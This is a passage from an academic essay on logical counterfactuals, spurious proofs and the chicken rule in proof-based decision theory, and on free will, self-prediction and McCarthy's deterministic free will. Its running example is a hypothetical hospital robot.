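Now let P be "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. The agent's search finds a proof of P, or of another statement with x greater than y, and it takes the five.
2. The universe pays 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the ten, so "if I take the ten I get 0" is true because its if-clause is false.
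4. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this by examining the two programs.
5. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
6. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. The proof is valid, but its conclusion is true only because the agent acts on it. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof has no error. A hospital robot with this fault would keep fetching a tray of five doses instead of a tray of ten, and its log would contain a correct proof that "if I fetch the larger tray, the ward gets nothing".

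An agent may fail to find a proof that exists, because a real search has a limit. Logicians have therefore proved bounded versions of Löb's theorem, for proofs of at most k steps. An earlier version assumed that the length of a proof that checks another grows only linearly with the length of the one being checked. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a proved polynomial bound, which is enough for the theorem.

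The same circularity can also be useful. Suppose each of two programs cooperates only if it can prove, within k steps, that the other will. Both cooperate once k is large enough, even though each seems stuck waiting for the other. This is because they cooperate if it is provable that they do, and by the bounded theorem that is enough for them to find the proof. *Math for AI safety* reports that researchers have formalised this kind of game theory in the proof checker Lean 4, and that their software can automatically generate a proof that two given programs cooperate.

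### Is the example rigged?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that a version of the agent that acts only on a proof of one particular statement isn't looking for the best action, so its failure is not very interesting. That seems fair. Demski and Garrabrant's agent considers any x and y, but they admit that they "slightly cheated", because a proof can only trigger taking the five, while the ten is the default. Slepnev's 2010 agent treats its actions alike and takes the highest payoff it finds, so the easy theorem "if I take the ten I get 10" would protect it.

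Slepnev later found a less artificial case, in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. (UDT is updateless decision theory, a relative of functional decision theory.) The agent receives a proof from another program, checks it, and, if it validly shows that some action is best, takes that action. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The other program looks for a proof of "action 1 yields 5, and any other action yields at most 5". If it finds one, the agent takes action 1, which makes the statement true. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists. So an agent can check every step of a proof and still be led to the worse action.

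*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a similar hazard for any policy that certifies claims such as "this model is safe". Given some standard assumptions about its reasoning, the policy will accept a claim whenever it can conclude that the claim would be correct if accepted.

A spurious proof can mislead an agent without anyone planning it. Demski and Garrabrant consider an even-handed agent that acts on the shortest proof it finds. In the plain five-and-ten problem, it takes the ten because the intended proof is short. But if the universe does a long calculation before paying the 10, the intended proof has to follow that calculation. The spurious proof needs only the fact that the agent takes the five, so it can skip the calculation and be shorter. An engineer could therefore cause the failure just by making the search start with short proofs to save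 time.

### Doing what one has proved one won't do

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair in which the agent, before comparing its options, checks whether there is any action it can prove it won't take. If there is, the agent takes that action at once. This is known as playing chicken with the universe, or the chicken rule.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) combines the rule with an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly determines whether a given statement is provable. If the agent's formal system proved that the agent won't take action 1, the agent would take it, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore contains no such proof, and the agent never applies the rule. A sound system also can't prove two different payoffs for the same action, because together they would imply that the agent doesn't take it. In Newcomb's problem, the one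 provable payoff for each action is the sensible one.

The oracle removes the arbitrary limit on proof length and gives the agent a clear standard, which is to take whatever action its formal system proves best, if any. But no ordinary program can be such an oracle, and the agent gives up if some action has no provable payoff.

*A solution to spurious counterfactuals*, a post from 2023, describes an agent that gets part of the benefit without an oracle. For each action, the agent searches proofs in order of length until it finds a payoff. If it first finds a proof that it won't take the action, it takes the action. If the shortest proof of a payoff has length n, then no proof of length n or less can show that the agent won't take that action, because the agent would then take it and arithmetic would be inconsistent. The agent therefore can't reach a payoff by first ruling the action out.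 A shorter misleading proof of some other kind could still exist, and the search may take impractically long.

The chicken rule fails in some environments where an action's utility depends on what is provable. Suppose action 2 yields medium utility. Action 1 yields the highest utility, unless the agent's system proves that the agent won't take it, in which case it yields the lowest. The system is sound and contains no such proof, so action 1 would yield the highest utility. But the system can't prove its own soundness. It can prove that the agent would take action 1 only if the chicken rule forced it to, and hence that action 1 yields the lowest utility, so the agent takes action 2.

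The rule would also cause a problem for a hospital that wants a proof that the robot won't open the cabinet without authorisation. If opening it is on the list of options, the robot's own formal system must not contain that proof, because the robot would respond by opening the cabinet. The hospital would have to prove this in a stronger system, or remove the action from the list before deliberation starts.

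### Controlling the order of the search

*UDT with known search order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) studies agents that have an oracle and know the order in which they test possible payoffs. For each action, the agent tests payoffs in order and stores the first provable one. It then takes the action with the highest stored payoff. Benson-Tilsen proved that the agent's choice depends only on the true payoffs and the first payoff it tests for each action. The theorem gives these results for the five-and-ten problem.

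| First payoff tested for the five | First payoff tested for the ten | What the agent takes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | The five |
| 0 | 0 | Depends on how it breaks ties |
| 10 | 10 | The ten |

In the top row, suppose it were provable that the agent won't take the ten. Then every payoff for the ten would be provable, so the agent would store 0, the first payoff it tests, and take the five. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that the agent won't take the ten. In the bottom row, the same supposition would make the agent store 10 for the ten. It could then prefer the five only if it had also stored 10 for the five, so the argument from Löb's theorem fails.

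Testing the best payoffs first therefore has the same effect as the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen also proved that, for this class of agents, no other search order guarantees the best action for every set of payoffs. A drawback is that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its code would keep an explicit chicken rule.

Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use an algorithm that goes through outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an action that provably leads to that outcome. It returns the first such action it finds. When two copies play the cooperate-or-defect game, each finds no action that provably scores 3, then proves that cooperating scores 2, and cooperates.

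The algorithm does badly at judging other programs. Soares and Fallenstein ask it to find the best action for a program that always outputs "Low", where High yields 3, Medium 2 and Low 1. The algorithm can prove that this program won't output Medium, so it can prove that if the program outputs Medium, it gets 3. If the algorithm tests Medium before High, it recommends Medium. In their longer paper, they ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent too. If not, it is hard to say how complicated a program must be before "what if it had chosen High?" makes sense.

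The longer paper also describes a game of Slepnev's in which greater predictive power is a disadvantage. A human and a proof-based agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. Each is paid their own number in dollars if the two add up to 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. The human expects the agent to predict whatever the human chooses, so the human writes 9. The agent predicts this, and its best reply is to write 1.

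### Random exploration and uncertainty

A more familiar repair is to make the agent occasionally take each action at random, which researchers call epsilon-exploration. If similar situations recur, the agent can learn from experience what the actions it usually rejects lead to. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it could treat those occasions as a separate case and learn nothing about the others. They suggest a rule similar to the chicken rule, in which the agent takes a different action if it is too sure which action it will take.

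Exploration shows what happens when an agent does something unpredictably, but doing the same thing as a matter of policy may have different results. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft that occurs only as rare, random exploration may not count against it. The agent could then learn that stealing is worthwhile, but no one would hire an agent that stole by policy. Exploration is also wasteful at the cabinet, where each random code uses up one of three tries.

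Another difficulty arises when an agent has several copies. In the discussion of the oracle model, a reader suggested adding a small chance that the agent is replaced with a random program. Slepnev replied that this would solve Newcomb's problem if the agent and the predictor's copy were always replaced together, which is a strong assumption. If they are replaced independently, the agent may again treat its copy's move as fixed.

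Uncertainty about the hardware doesn't help much. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still make the usual mistake when reasoning about that case. The other 5% may come from hardware faults, and an action that happens only when the circuits fail looks worse than it is, as in the cosmic ray example.

Uncertainty about logical facts is more promising, because an agent that hasn't finished computing its choice has good reason to be unsure of it. Standard probability theory rules out such uncertainty by giving every logical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that knew its own code would again have to divide by zero to evaluate its rejected actions. Demski and Garrabrant note that dropping this requirement doesn't remove the problem, since a limited agent may still work out what it will do. Benson-Tilsen adds that a probabilistic chicken rule may give the rejected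 actions only an infinitesimal probability.

### What remains unsolved

*Embedded Agency* lists logical counterfactuals among its open problems. The problem is how an agent should reason about taking action B when it can prove that it will take action A. The paper also leaves open how much control an agent has over programs that are similar to it but not exact copies.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the right answer looks easy to us because we describe the problem first and then plug in one agent or another, which already separates the agent from its surroundings. An agent inside the problem has no such view of itself, but a robot's builder does. If the hospital knows which robots run the program, it can cut all their outputs together and calculate the result without searching for proofs. This method doesn't help an agent that has to find its own copies, or one that meets a program only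 roughly like its own.

By 2021 Demski thought the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled", provided that some mathematics worked out. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he added that he was somewhat less confident because he had not yet developed a detailed theory.

Later work has made more progress on whether an agent would keep its way of deciding. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches proofs for several versions of updateless decision theory. Earlier agents had to prove that their future selves would act well, which Löb's theorem made difficult, but agents that maximise expected utility avoid this obstacle. According to one of the theorems, a certain kind of updateless agent never strictly prefers modifying itself to taking the best action that leaves it unmodified. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a working note from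 2026, tries to extend the theorem to agents that don't know every logical truth. But the theorem compares expected payoffs conditional on each action, so it assumes that rejected actions have sensible expected payoffs.

On the orthodox view, every conditional with an impossible if-clause is true. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, argues against this with examples from the theory of computation. No algorithm can decide which formulas of first-order logic are valid, or which programs eventually halt. Yet it is true that if validity were decidable, halting would be too, and false that if validity were decidable, arithmetical truth would be too. Więckowski (2025), in *On the Proof-Theoretic Structure of Counterfactual Inference*, gives rules for drawing conclusions from counterfactual assumptions without using possible worlds.

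Jenny's examples make it more believable that "if I took the ten, I would get nothing" could be false even for an agent that provably takes the five. But the theory of computation has an established way to check such claims, which is to suppose that a device answers every question about validity and ask what an ordinary program could compute with its help. The nearest equivalent for an agent's own choice is to replace the agent's output and see what follows, and someone must again decide which other programs' outputs change with it.

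## How much the agent may know about its own choice

McCarthy and Hayes let a reasoning program treat its options as open because it has not yet computed which one it will take. The cabinet robot might therefore lose its options by learning too much about itself. Ignorance may also be too weak a justification for treating options as open, since an agent may not know what it will do even when it can do only one thing.

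### Why no decider can foresee every decision

*A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) argues that some of this ignorance is unavoidable. Lloyd defines a "decider" as anything that takes in information, processes it and makes a decision. He considers deciders that answer yes or no and that a computer could in principle simulate.

Given descriptions of a decider and a problem, no general method can always work out whether the decider will answer yes, answer no or never answer. If such a method existed, we could build a decider that applies it to itself, then answers no if the method predicts yes, and yes otherwise. The method would be wrong about this decider. The argument adapts Alan Turing's proof that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will ever halt.

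Real deciders have deadlines. If silence after T steps counts as a no, prediction becomes possible, because one can run the decider for T steps and look at the answer. But Lloyd shows that no general method always finishes within the same limit. Imagine a table that contains every decider's answers within T steps:

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Decider 1** | **yes** | no | no |
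| **Decider 2** | no | **no** | yes |
| **Decider 3** | yes | yes | **yes** |

If some method could work out any entry within the limit, another decider could use it to find the entries on the diagonal and reverse them. That decider would answer no to problem 1, yes to problem 2, no to problem 3, and so on. Since it keeps to the limit, it must have its own row, say row 50. But then its answer to problem 50 would have to be the reverse of itself, which is impossible. Any general method must therefore sometimes take longer than the deciders it predicts.

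The same reasoning applies to a decider that answers questions about itself. Lloyd concludes that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself".

### Lloyd's test

Lloyd turns these results into a test that a decider gives itself:

1. Am I a decider?
2. Do I reach my decisions by reasoning that a computer could simulate in principle?
3. Can I simulate, at least partially, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
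4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

Anyone who honestly answers yes, yes, yes and no to the questions in Lloyd's test will probably believe that they have free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to simulate anything. A phone's operating system seems to pass, since it has to allocate memory to itself as well as to other programs, and it can't predict its decisions without running its algorithms. Wiring a device to give the passing answers would be cheating, but Lloyd doesn't mind, because the test is only about the decider's own sense of freedom.

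The test therefore doesn't show that anything has free will. Lloyd says compatibilists can take his results to justify a central feature of free will, while incompatibilists can take them to explain an illusion.

The proof is also weaker than some of his conclusions. It shows that a general method must fail or be slow in some cases, but those cases may be rare and contrived, and any particular decision may still be easy to foresee. Lloyd always ordered the same lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe after a long look at the menu, and his wife knew beforehand what he would order. An outside computer that can run about T² steps can predict every decider in the table. The cabinet robot could sometimes predict itself too. If its program begins with the rule "if the nurse has shown no authorisation, ask her", the robot can foresee that choice by reading the line, without doing the scoring. Lloyd says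 that a decider that answers yes to all four questions is lying, but this robot would be telling the truth about that decision.

### Betting on one's own choice

Some philosophers think that an agent can't predict its choice while it is still deliberating, however easy the prediction would be for someone else. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis from a strong one. The weak thesis is that the agent can't give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1, and the strong thesis is that it can't give them probabilities at all.

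Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi defended the strong thesis with arguments about betting. A standard way to measure someone's probability for an event is to find the price at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet on it. If that price is 90 for a bet that pays 200, their probability is 45%.

Spohn argued that bets do not reveal an agent's probabilities for its own actions. The robot scores asking the nurse at 8 and entering 417 at 5. Suppose it can pay 10 for a bet that returns 15 if it enters 417. The gain of 5 would raise the score for entering 417 to 10, above the score for asking the nurse, so the robot should take the bet and enter the code. If it can instead pay 4 for a bet that returns 6, the score for entering 417 rises only to 7, and it should decline. Both bets cost two-thirds of what they return, so a robot with a fixed probability for entering 417 should accept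 both or decline both. Because the robot's decision depends only on the size of the gain, Spohn concluded that it has no such probability.

Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses a bet on the better option. If a bet pays 10 when the robot asks the nurse, the robot can ask her and collect, so it should be willing to pay any price up to 10. It must then assign probability 1 to asking, so it is certain that it won't enter 417. But in Levi's view, if an agent is certain that it won't perform an action, that action isn't available to it. Only the best options would be left, so principles of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. Levi doesn't claim that probabilities for one's own options are contradictory, but he thinks an agent can't use them to calculate expected values, which makes them useless in deliberation.

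Rabinowicz replies that being willing to ask and bet is different from being willing to bet. A motorist behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but he won't accelerate if he has any doubt that he will swerve. In the same way, a robot that isn't quite sure it will ask shouldn't pay 10 for the bet. Levi answers that this doubt can't arise, because asking and betting together is one of the robot's options.

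Rabinowicz agrees that ordinary bets can't measure these probabilities, because offering someone a bet on an action can change how likely they are to do it. But he thinks this is a fault in the method of measurement. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, gives an example of the same problem that doesn't involve choice. He is almost certain that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for it. This reply seems right, and a robot's builder hardly needs the bets, since the robot's probabilities are numbers in its memory.

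Hájek also rejects Levi's claim that an option is unavailable to an agent who is certain not to choose it. Someone who is certain that they will choose the red wine can still choose the white. And an agent that is certain it will choose rationally may still have to work out which choice is rational. The robot, for example, can know from the start that it will take the option with the highest score without yet knowing which option that is.

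Even if the robot is certain what it will choose, it still has its other options, though it may have no reason to keep deliberating. If it has simulated its whole deliberation and found that it will ask the nurse, it has already compared the options and would gain nothing by comparing them again. The score for entering 417 is still as correct as before, and the robot can use it if the nurse walks away.

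### What the probabilities are for

Spohn also argued more simply that probabilities for acts play no role in a decision, because an agent chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act is. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) quotes James Joyce, who accepts part of this. He says that reasoning from "I am likely to do A" to "I should do A" is always fallacious, but that we can prevent it without banning the probabilities, by keeping the probability of an act out of the calculation of its own expected utility. The agent that took the five-dollar bill because of a spurious proof made a similar mistake.

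Banning the probabilities would also affect the agent's other forecasts. Suppose the robot thinks that the patient has an 80% chance of getting the drug if it asks the nurse and a 10% chance if it doesn't. If it tells the pharmacy that the overall chance is 66%, it has implicitly given asking a probability of

(0.66 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.8.

So on the strong thesis, the robot can't make this forecast while it deliberates. In Hájek's example, a man is choosing between Italy and Iraq for a holiday, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq. The thesis implies that, while he deliberates, he can't have any opinion about how likely she is to worry.

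Levi concludes that Newcomb's problem is not a proper decision problem when it is described by the predictor's record, because the agent would have to assign a probability to its own choice. To get from that record to the chance that the money is there given each choice, the agent needs a probability for the prediction, and a probability for its own choice follows from that.

Probabilities for one's own acts can also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that an agent can save time by thinking less about unattractive options that it will probably reject. They matter more when the agent's inclinations are evidence about its surroundings. Suppose the lamp on the side compartment is out, and an engineer has forecast which button the robot will press and made the other one live. The forecast is 99% accurate whichever button the robot presses. If q is the robot's probability for pressing left, the chance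 that the left button is live is

0.01q + 0.99(1 − q).

When q is 0.9, this is about 11%, so a causal decision theorist would tell the robot to press right. But as the robot becomes more inclined to press right, the left button becomes more likely to be live. The robot settles only when q is 0.5 and the two buttons look equally good. Philosophers call the standard case of this kind Death in Damascus. Here the robot's probability for pressing left affects the value of pressing left only as evidence about the buttons, and isn't itself a reason to press left.

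Hájek describes a theory by Brian Skyrms in which every deliberating agent starts with a probability for each option, works out the expected utilities, raises the probabilities of the options that do better than its present mixture, and repeats. Usually one option ends up with a probability close to 1. On this view, deliberation largely consists of revising predictions about oneself.

### Two questions about toast

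In *Heart of DARCness*, Liu and Price (2019) defend a restricted version of Levi's thesis. They imagine a guest at a bed and breakfast whose host asks him whether he will have toast and whether he expects to order toast today. While he is making up his mind, he can answer the second question only by answering the first, which he does by thinking about toast rather than studying his past breakfasts. Philosophers call this feature of first-person thought "transparency". According to Liu and Price, it prevents a deliberating agent from settling what it will do by looking at evidence about itself.

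They are not worried that this leaves gaps in the agent's probabilities, because any agent that takes time to revise its opinions will have such gaps. Suppose Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it, but has since found new evidence and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that she is 75% confident now, and there is no new figure to report yet.

Liu and Price allow the guest to remember an earlier prediction or to carry a phone that forecasts his breakfasts, because neither the memory nor the phone is responsible for his choice. They also think much of the dispute is about words. Joyce, for example, agrees with Levi that an agent shouldn't weigh its options by how likely it is to take them.

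This suggests a sensible design for the robot, in which one module forecasts its choices for the pharmacy while the planner scores the options. The planner may use the forecast as evidence about things like which buttons are live, but it shouldn't score an option higher because the robot is forecast to choose it. The agent predicts its own choice while deliberating if both modules count as the agent, but not if only the planner does.

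### What a deliberator has to believe

*Closing the door on the belief in ability thesis* cites Dana Nelkin's observation that nearly everyone in the free will debate thinks rational deliberation presupposes a belief in freedom. They disagree about what the belief is. Carl Ginet and Richard Taylor take it to be a belief in a freedom that determinism would rule out, while Daniel Dennett and Kapitan think the choice need only be open as far as the agent knows.

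Nelkin thinks ignorance is not enough, because deliberators must also regard their own deliberation as what explains the action they end up taking. Derk Pereboom combines similar ideas. According to *Précis of Derk Pereboom’s Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, he is a sceptic about free will who nevertheless holds that people can deliberate rationally while believing that earlier causes determine their actions. He sets two main conditions:

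- The agent isn't certain which option it will take, and none of the options conflicts, as far as it can tell, with anything it regards as settled.
- For each option, the agent believes that if it judged that option best, it would normally take it as a result.

The robot can meet both conditions and have correct beliefs about its own construction. But Chevarie-Cossette argues in *Sceptical Deliberations* that someone who believes they never have true alternatives can't deliberate entirely rationally, because deliberating is closely connected with deciding.

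David Velleman explains the openness of a choice without relying on ignorance. On his view, an intention is a kind of belief that makes itself true. Suppose the robot carries out whatever it writes in a plan register. Whether it writes "I will ask the nurse" or "I will enter 417", the sentence will be true, so the evidence doesn't force it to write either one. It doesn't have this freedom when it records the temperature of the ward, because writing down a temperature doesn't make it true.

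This describes a real difference between deciding and predicting, but it doesn't settle what the robot should write. "I will guess 123" would also come true, so the robot still has to compare the options. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* argues that accounts on which evidence leaves the agent unconstrained have significant problems, and that accounts based on ignorance, like those of Levi and Kapitan, are more promising.

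### A deterministic machine that believes it is free

*A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022) traces the sense of freedom to the time that computation takes. In Blum and Blum's Conscious Turing Machine, many specialised processors compete at every clock tick to put one small piece of information into a short-term memory, and the machine broadcasts the winning piece to all of them. Blum and Blum call these broadcasts conscious thoughts. The machine normally involves chance, but they make it deterministic by replacing chance with a formula whose outputs look random.

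Suppose the machine is playing chess. It broadcasts the question of which move to make, then some suggested moves, then some of their consequences. Most of the processing is never broadcast, so the final move may seem to come from nowhere. But until it settles on a move, the machine knows that it has choices, that it can evaluate them, and that the decision will be its own. Blum and Blum say that this knowledge produces the feeling of free will.

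They disagree with Lloyd, who attributes the feeling to unpredictability, and they seem to be right. A program calculating the millionth digit of π can't predict its answer either, but it has no options to choose between.

Blum and Blum also claim that such a machine can "rightly" believe in its own free will, but they define free will as the ability to violate physics and conclude that nothing has it, so by their definition the belief is false. It is true only of what they call the exercise of free will, which is choosing whichever of several options one believes has the greatest utility. Their definition is also stricter than most incompatibilists need, since nobody has to break the laws of nature if those laws leave more than one future open.

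### The locked door

Suppose the robot has to leave the ward and can see a door on the left and one on the right. Someone has secretly locked the right-hand door, and the robot isn't strong enough to force it. The robot hasn't computed which door it will choose, and it believes that it could leave by either. It can deliberate sensibly even though it can't leave by the right-hand door.

Not knowing what one will do is different from being able to do otherwise. McCarthy and Hayes's formal definition of "can" correctly implies that the robot cannot leave by the locked door, because no sequence of signals on its output lines would take it through. Their remark about ignorance explains why a program may consult that definition before it has chosen, but ignorance does not create the ability. Velleman's test also gives the correct answer, because the sentence "I will leave by the right-hand door"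 would be false if the robot wrote it in its plan register.

Peter van Inwagen used a variant in which the agent knows that one of the doors is locked but not which one. He thought that such an agent couldn't deliberate about which door to leave by, although it could deliberate about which to try. Here are four versions for the robot:

| Situation | Does it know which door it will choose? | Can it leave by either door, under the cut? | Can it rationally deliberate about which door to leave by? |
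|---|---|---|---|
| Both doors unlocked | No | Yes | Yes |
| Right-hand door secretly locked | No | No | Yes |
| One door locked, and it knows this but not which | No | No | No, only about which to try |
| Both unlocked, and it has a certain forecast that it will go left | Yes | Yes | Disputed |

Pereboom's second condition explains the third row, because the robot doesn't believe of each door that it would leave by that door if it judged doing so best. *Pereboom’s Defense of Deliberation-Compatibilism* (2019) objects that he still can't explain the relevant difference between a scenario where deliberation would be irrational and one that a compatibilist considers suitable for deliberation.

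An incompatibilist can go further and argue that determinism makes the first row like the second. If the robot is going to turn left, the past and the laws already ensure that it won't leave by the right-hand door, just as a lock would. A compatibilist can point out that the lock would stop it even if the robot's planner chose the right-hand door, whereas in the first row the robot would go through. But the planner wasn't going to choose that door, so the compatibilist still has to explain why we may let the planner's choice vary when we ask what the robot can do.

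## Giving a deterministic agent alternatives to choose between

McCarthy describes a machine that has a theory of what each action would lead to, but this theory doesn't specify which action the machine will take. A second theory contains a deterministic rule that picks the action with the preferred result. He calls this combination simple deterministic free will, or SDFW.

### Greedy John

McCarthy formalises SDFW in the situation calculus, a logical language in which Result(a, s) names the situation that follows if an agent does action a in situation s. Axioms about Result don't specify which action occurs, so several futures branch from each situation. Occurs(e, s) means that event e does occur in s, so Result(e, s) is the next situation. If the axioms specify what occurs in every situation, only one branch remains and the theory is deterministic.

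Two formulas describe an agent with two actions:

1. Occurs(Does(actor, Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s)), s)
2. Choose(actor, a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if Prefers(actor, Result(a₁, s), Result(a₂, s)), and otherwise a₂

McCarthy's example is greedy John, who always prefers to be richer:

- Result(A₁, S₀) = S₁
- Result(A₂, S₀) = S₂
- Wealth(John, S₁) = $2,000,000
- Wealth(John, S₂) = $1,000,000
- for all s and s′, Wealth(John, s) > Wealth(John, s′) → Prefers(John, s, s′)

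The lines about Result don't specify what John will do. He prefers S₁ to S₂ because he is richer in S₁, so formula 2 returns A₁, and formula 1 then gives Occurs(Does(John, A₁), S₀). John never reaches S₂, but he needed a description of it to compare it with S₁.

A builder would have to add the axioms, omitted by McCarthy for simplicity, stating that A₁ and A₂ are the only actions available. They would also have to rule out John preferring both S₁ to S₂ and S₂ to S₁. The wealth axiom allows this, and formula 2 would then return A₂ if the actions were listed in the other order. If John is indifferent, he takes whichever action is listed second.

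Result(a, s) is an approximate situation that the agent uses for deciding, not a complete state of the world. S₂ might include John's bank balance but not the positions of his atoms. McCarthy thinks that working out what kind of thing Result(a, s) should be is part of the problem of building human-level AI. He also considered letting agents prefer actions directly, but he couldn't see how to represent such preferences except through the resulting situations. The cabinet robot's builder can follow him by including "the standing rule has been broken" in the situation that results from entering 417.

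Whether a system has simple deterministic free will (SDFW) depends on its structure as well as its behaviour. A tic-tac-toe program that compares moves has it, but one that looks up each position in a table doesn't, even if the two always play the same moves.

McCarthy also sketches how an agent could value having choices. Situation A is at least as free as situation B if the agent can achieve with a single action from A everything it could achieve with a single action from B. A robot that prefers freer situations has an extra reason not to guess at the keypad, since a lockout would remove an option. But people sometimes want fewer options, as when they cut off their own retreat or make a promise, and McCarthy found it too difficult to formalise the conditions under which they do.

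### "I can, but I won't"

In his 2000 paper, McCarthy separates what an agent can achieve from what it knows about what it can achieve. The cut defines the former. For the latter he offers a minimal set of axioms, which a robot could use to reason about itself:

- Possible(a, s) → Can(Result(a, s), s)
- If Can(Result(a, s), s), and every other situation the agent can reach from s is less good than Result(a, s), then Should(a, s).
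- If Can(Result(a, s), s), and Result(a′, s) is less good than Result(a, s), then ¬WillDo(a′, s).

(The word "other" is in McCarthy's explanation but missing from his formula. Without it, the best situation would have to be worse than itself.)

The cabinet robot scores asking the nurse at 8 and entering 417 at 5, and both actions are possible. It can therefore derive both Can(Result(enter 417, s), s) and ¬WillDo(enter 417, s), which together mean "I can, but I won't". These are consistent because Can depends on Possible and not on WillDo. Proving that it won't enter 417 doesn't change the value of Result(enter 417, s). In the five-and-ten problem, by contrast, "if I take the ten I get 0" became true only because the agent didn't take the ten.

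The philosopher Patrick Suppes had connected free action with complexity, and McCarthy presents these axioms as evidence that very little complexity is needed. But the axioms are incomplete as a decision procedure. None of them implies that the robot will do what it should, and if two actions tie for best, neither counts as what the robot should do. Formulas 1 and 2 of SDFW fill both gaps.

### The consequence argument

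Many philosophers regard the consequence argument as the best argument that determinism rules out a choice between alternatives. Carl Ginet published a version in 1966, and van Inwagen developed the best-known one. The argument is that if determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and the remote past, and since we have no choice about either, we have no choice about our acts.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) sets out van Inwagen's formal version. Np means that p is true and nobody has, or ever had, any choice about whether p. □p now means that p is logically necessary. There are two rules:

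- Alpha: from □p, infer Np.
- Beta: from Np and N(p → q), infer Nq.

Beta seems plausible. For example, if nobody has a choice about whether the sun explodes, or about whether life on earth ends if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether life on earth ends.

Let H describe the complete state of the world at some time before there were any agents, let L be all the laws of nature, and let P be any truth, for example that the robot doesn't enter 417.

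1. □((H ∧ L) → P), by determinism.
2. □(H → (L → P)), from 1 by logic.
3. N(H → (L → P)), from 2 by Alpha.
4. NH, because nobody has a choice about the distant past.
5. N(L → P), from 3 and 4 by Beta.
6. NL, because nobody has a choice about the laws.
7. NP, from 5 and 6 by Beta.

The argument uses Beta to infer that the robot has no choice about its act from the claim that it has no choice about the past (H) or the laws (L). This doesn't imply that the robot's behaviour is logically necessary, since H and L could both have been false.

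Beta is invalid as van Inwagen stated it. McKay and Johnson imagined a fair coin that nobody tosses, although somebody could have. Nobody has a choice about whether it fails to land heads, because nobody can make it land heads, and the same goes for tails. But somebody has a choice about whether it lands neither way, because they could toss it. Alpha and Beta together imply that if Np and Nq are true, so is N(p ∧ q), and the coin is a counterexample.

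Van Inwagen conceded the point and changed N to mean, roughly, that nobody can do anything such that p might then be false. Somebody could toss the coin and it might land heads, so on this reading Np was false from the start. Lynn Baker has argued that van Inwagen's exact wording goes too far, because it would leave nobody with a choice about anything even if determinism were false (reported in Sekatskaya and Schurz 2021, *Alternative Possibilities and the Meaning of 'Can'*). Others keep the original N but replace Beta with the rule that Np and □(p → q) imply Nq. NP then follows immediately from N(H ∧ L) and step 1, so a compatibilist needs more than the coin example to answer the argument.

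### Why SDFW doesn't answer it

An incompatibilist can accept every formula in SDFW. The axioms about Result leave out H and most of L, so they leave both actions open. If we added the complete past and the laws, we would have an axiom for what occurs in every situation, and only one branch would remain. McCarthy's other axioms derive Can from Possible, but they don't define Possible or imply that the robot has a choice in van Inwagen's sense.

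The cut doesn't settle whether the robot has a choice about P either. If we put 4, 1, 7 on the robot's freed output lines, the altered system has the same past as the real one, but P is false in it. If we treat this system as a way the world could have been, then by step 1, L must be false in it too. So anyone who uses the cut to show that the robot has a choice about P must explain why the robot doesn't also have a choice about the laws. Treating the altered system only as a tool for calculation avoids this problem, but then the system is no reply to van Inwagen.

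McCarthy wasn't trying to answer him. He declined to "console those who find determinism distressing" and said readers could call SDFW imitation free will if their philosophy required it.

### Which step compatibilists reject

On the conditional analysis, being able to do something means one would do it if one tried. The robot would fail if it tried to change the past or the laws, so steps 4 and 6 are true. But it would succeed if it tried to enter 417, so step 7 is false and Beta must be invalid. Incompatibilists replied that Beta is more believable than the conditional analysis, which Lehrer's and Chisholm's cases had already discredited.

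Michael Slote also rejects the inference, but without analysing ability. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on compatibilism explains, he thinks we call a fact unavoidable for someone when it has nothing to do with their agency. Caesar's crossing of the Rubicon, for example, is unavoidable for us. On his view, the consequence argument starts from facts of that kind and then wrongly extends the word "unavoidable" to a person's own actions.

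More recent compatibilists, including Kadri Vihvelin, Michael Fara and Michael Smith, explain abilities as dispositions. A glass is fragile because of how it is made, even if nobody ever drops it. To find out whether the robot can enter 417, we hold fixed whatever in its make-up underlies the ability and consider a range of other circumstances. If the robot would enter 417 when the nurse showed authorisation, or in an emergency, it has the ability now, although it won't use it. On these accounts, the circumstances we consider needn't share our exact past and laws. The accounts also explain why someone like Larry can't take the candy, since his phobia is part of what we hold fixed.

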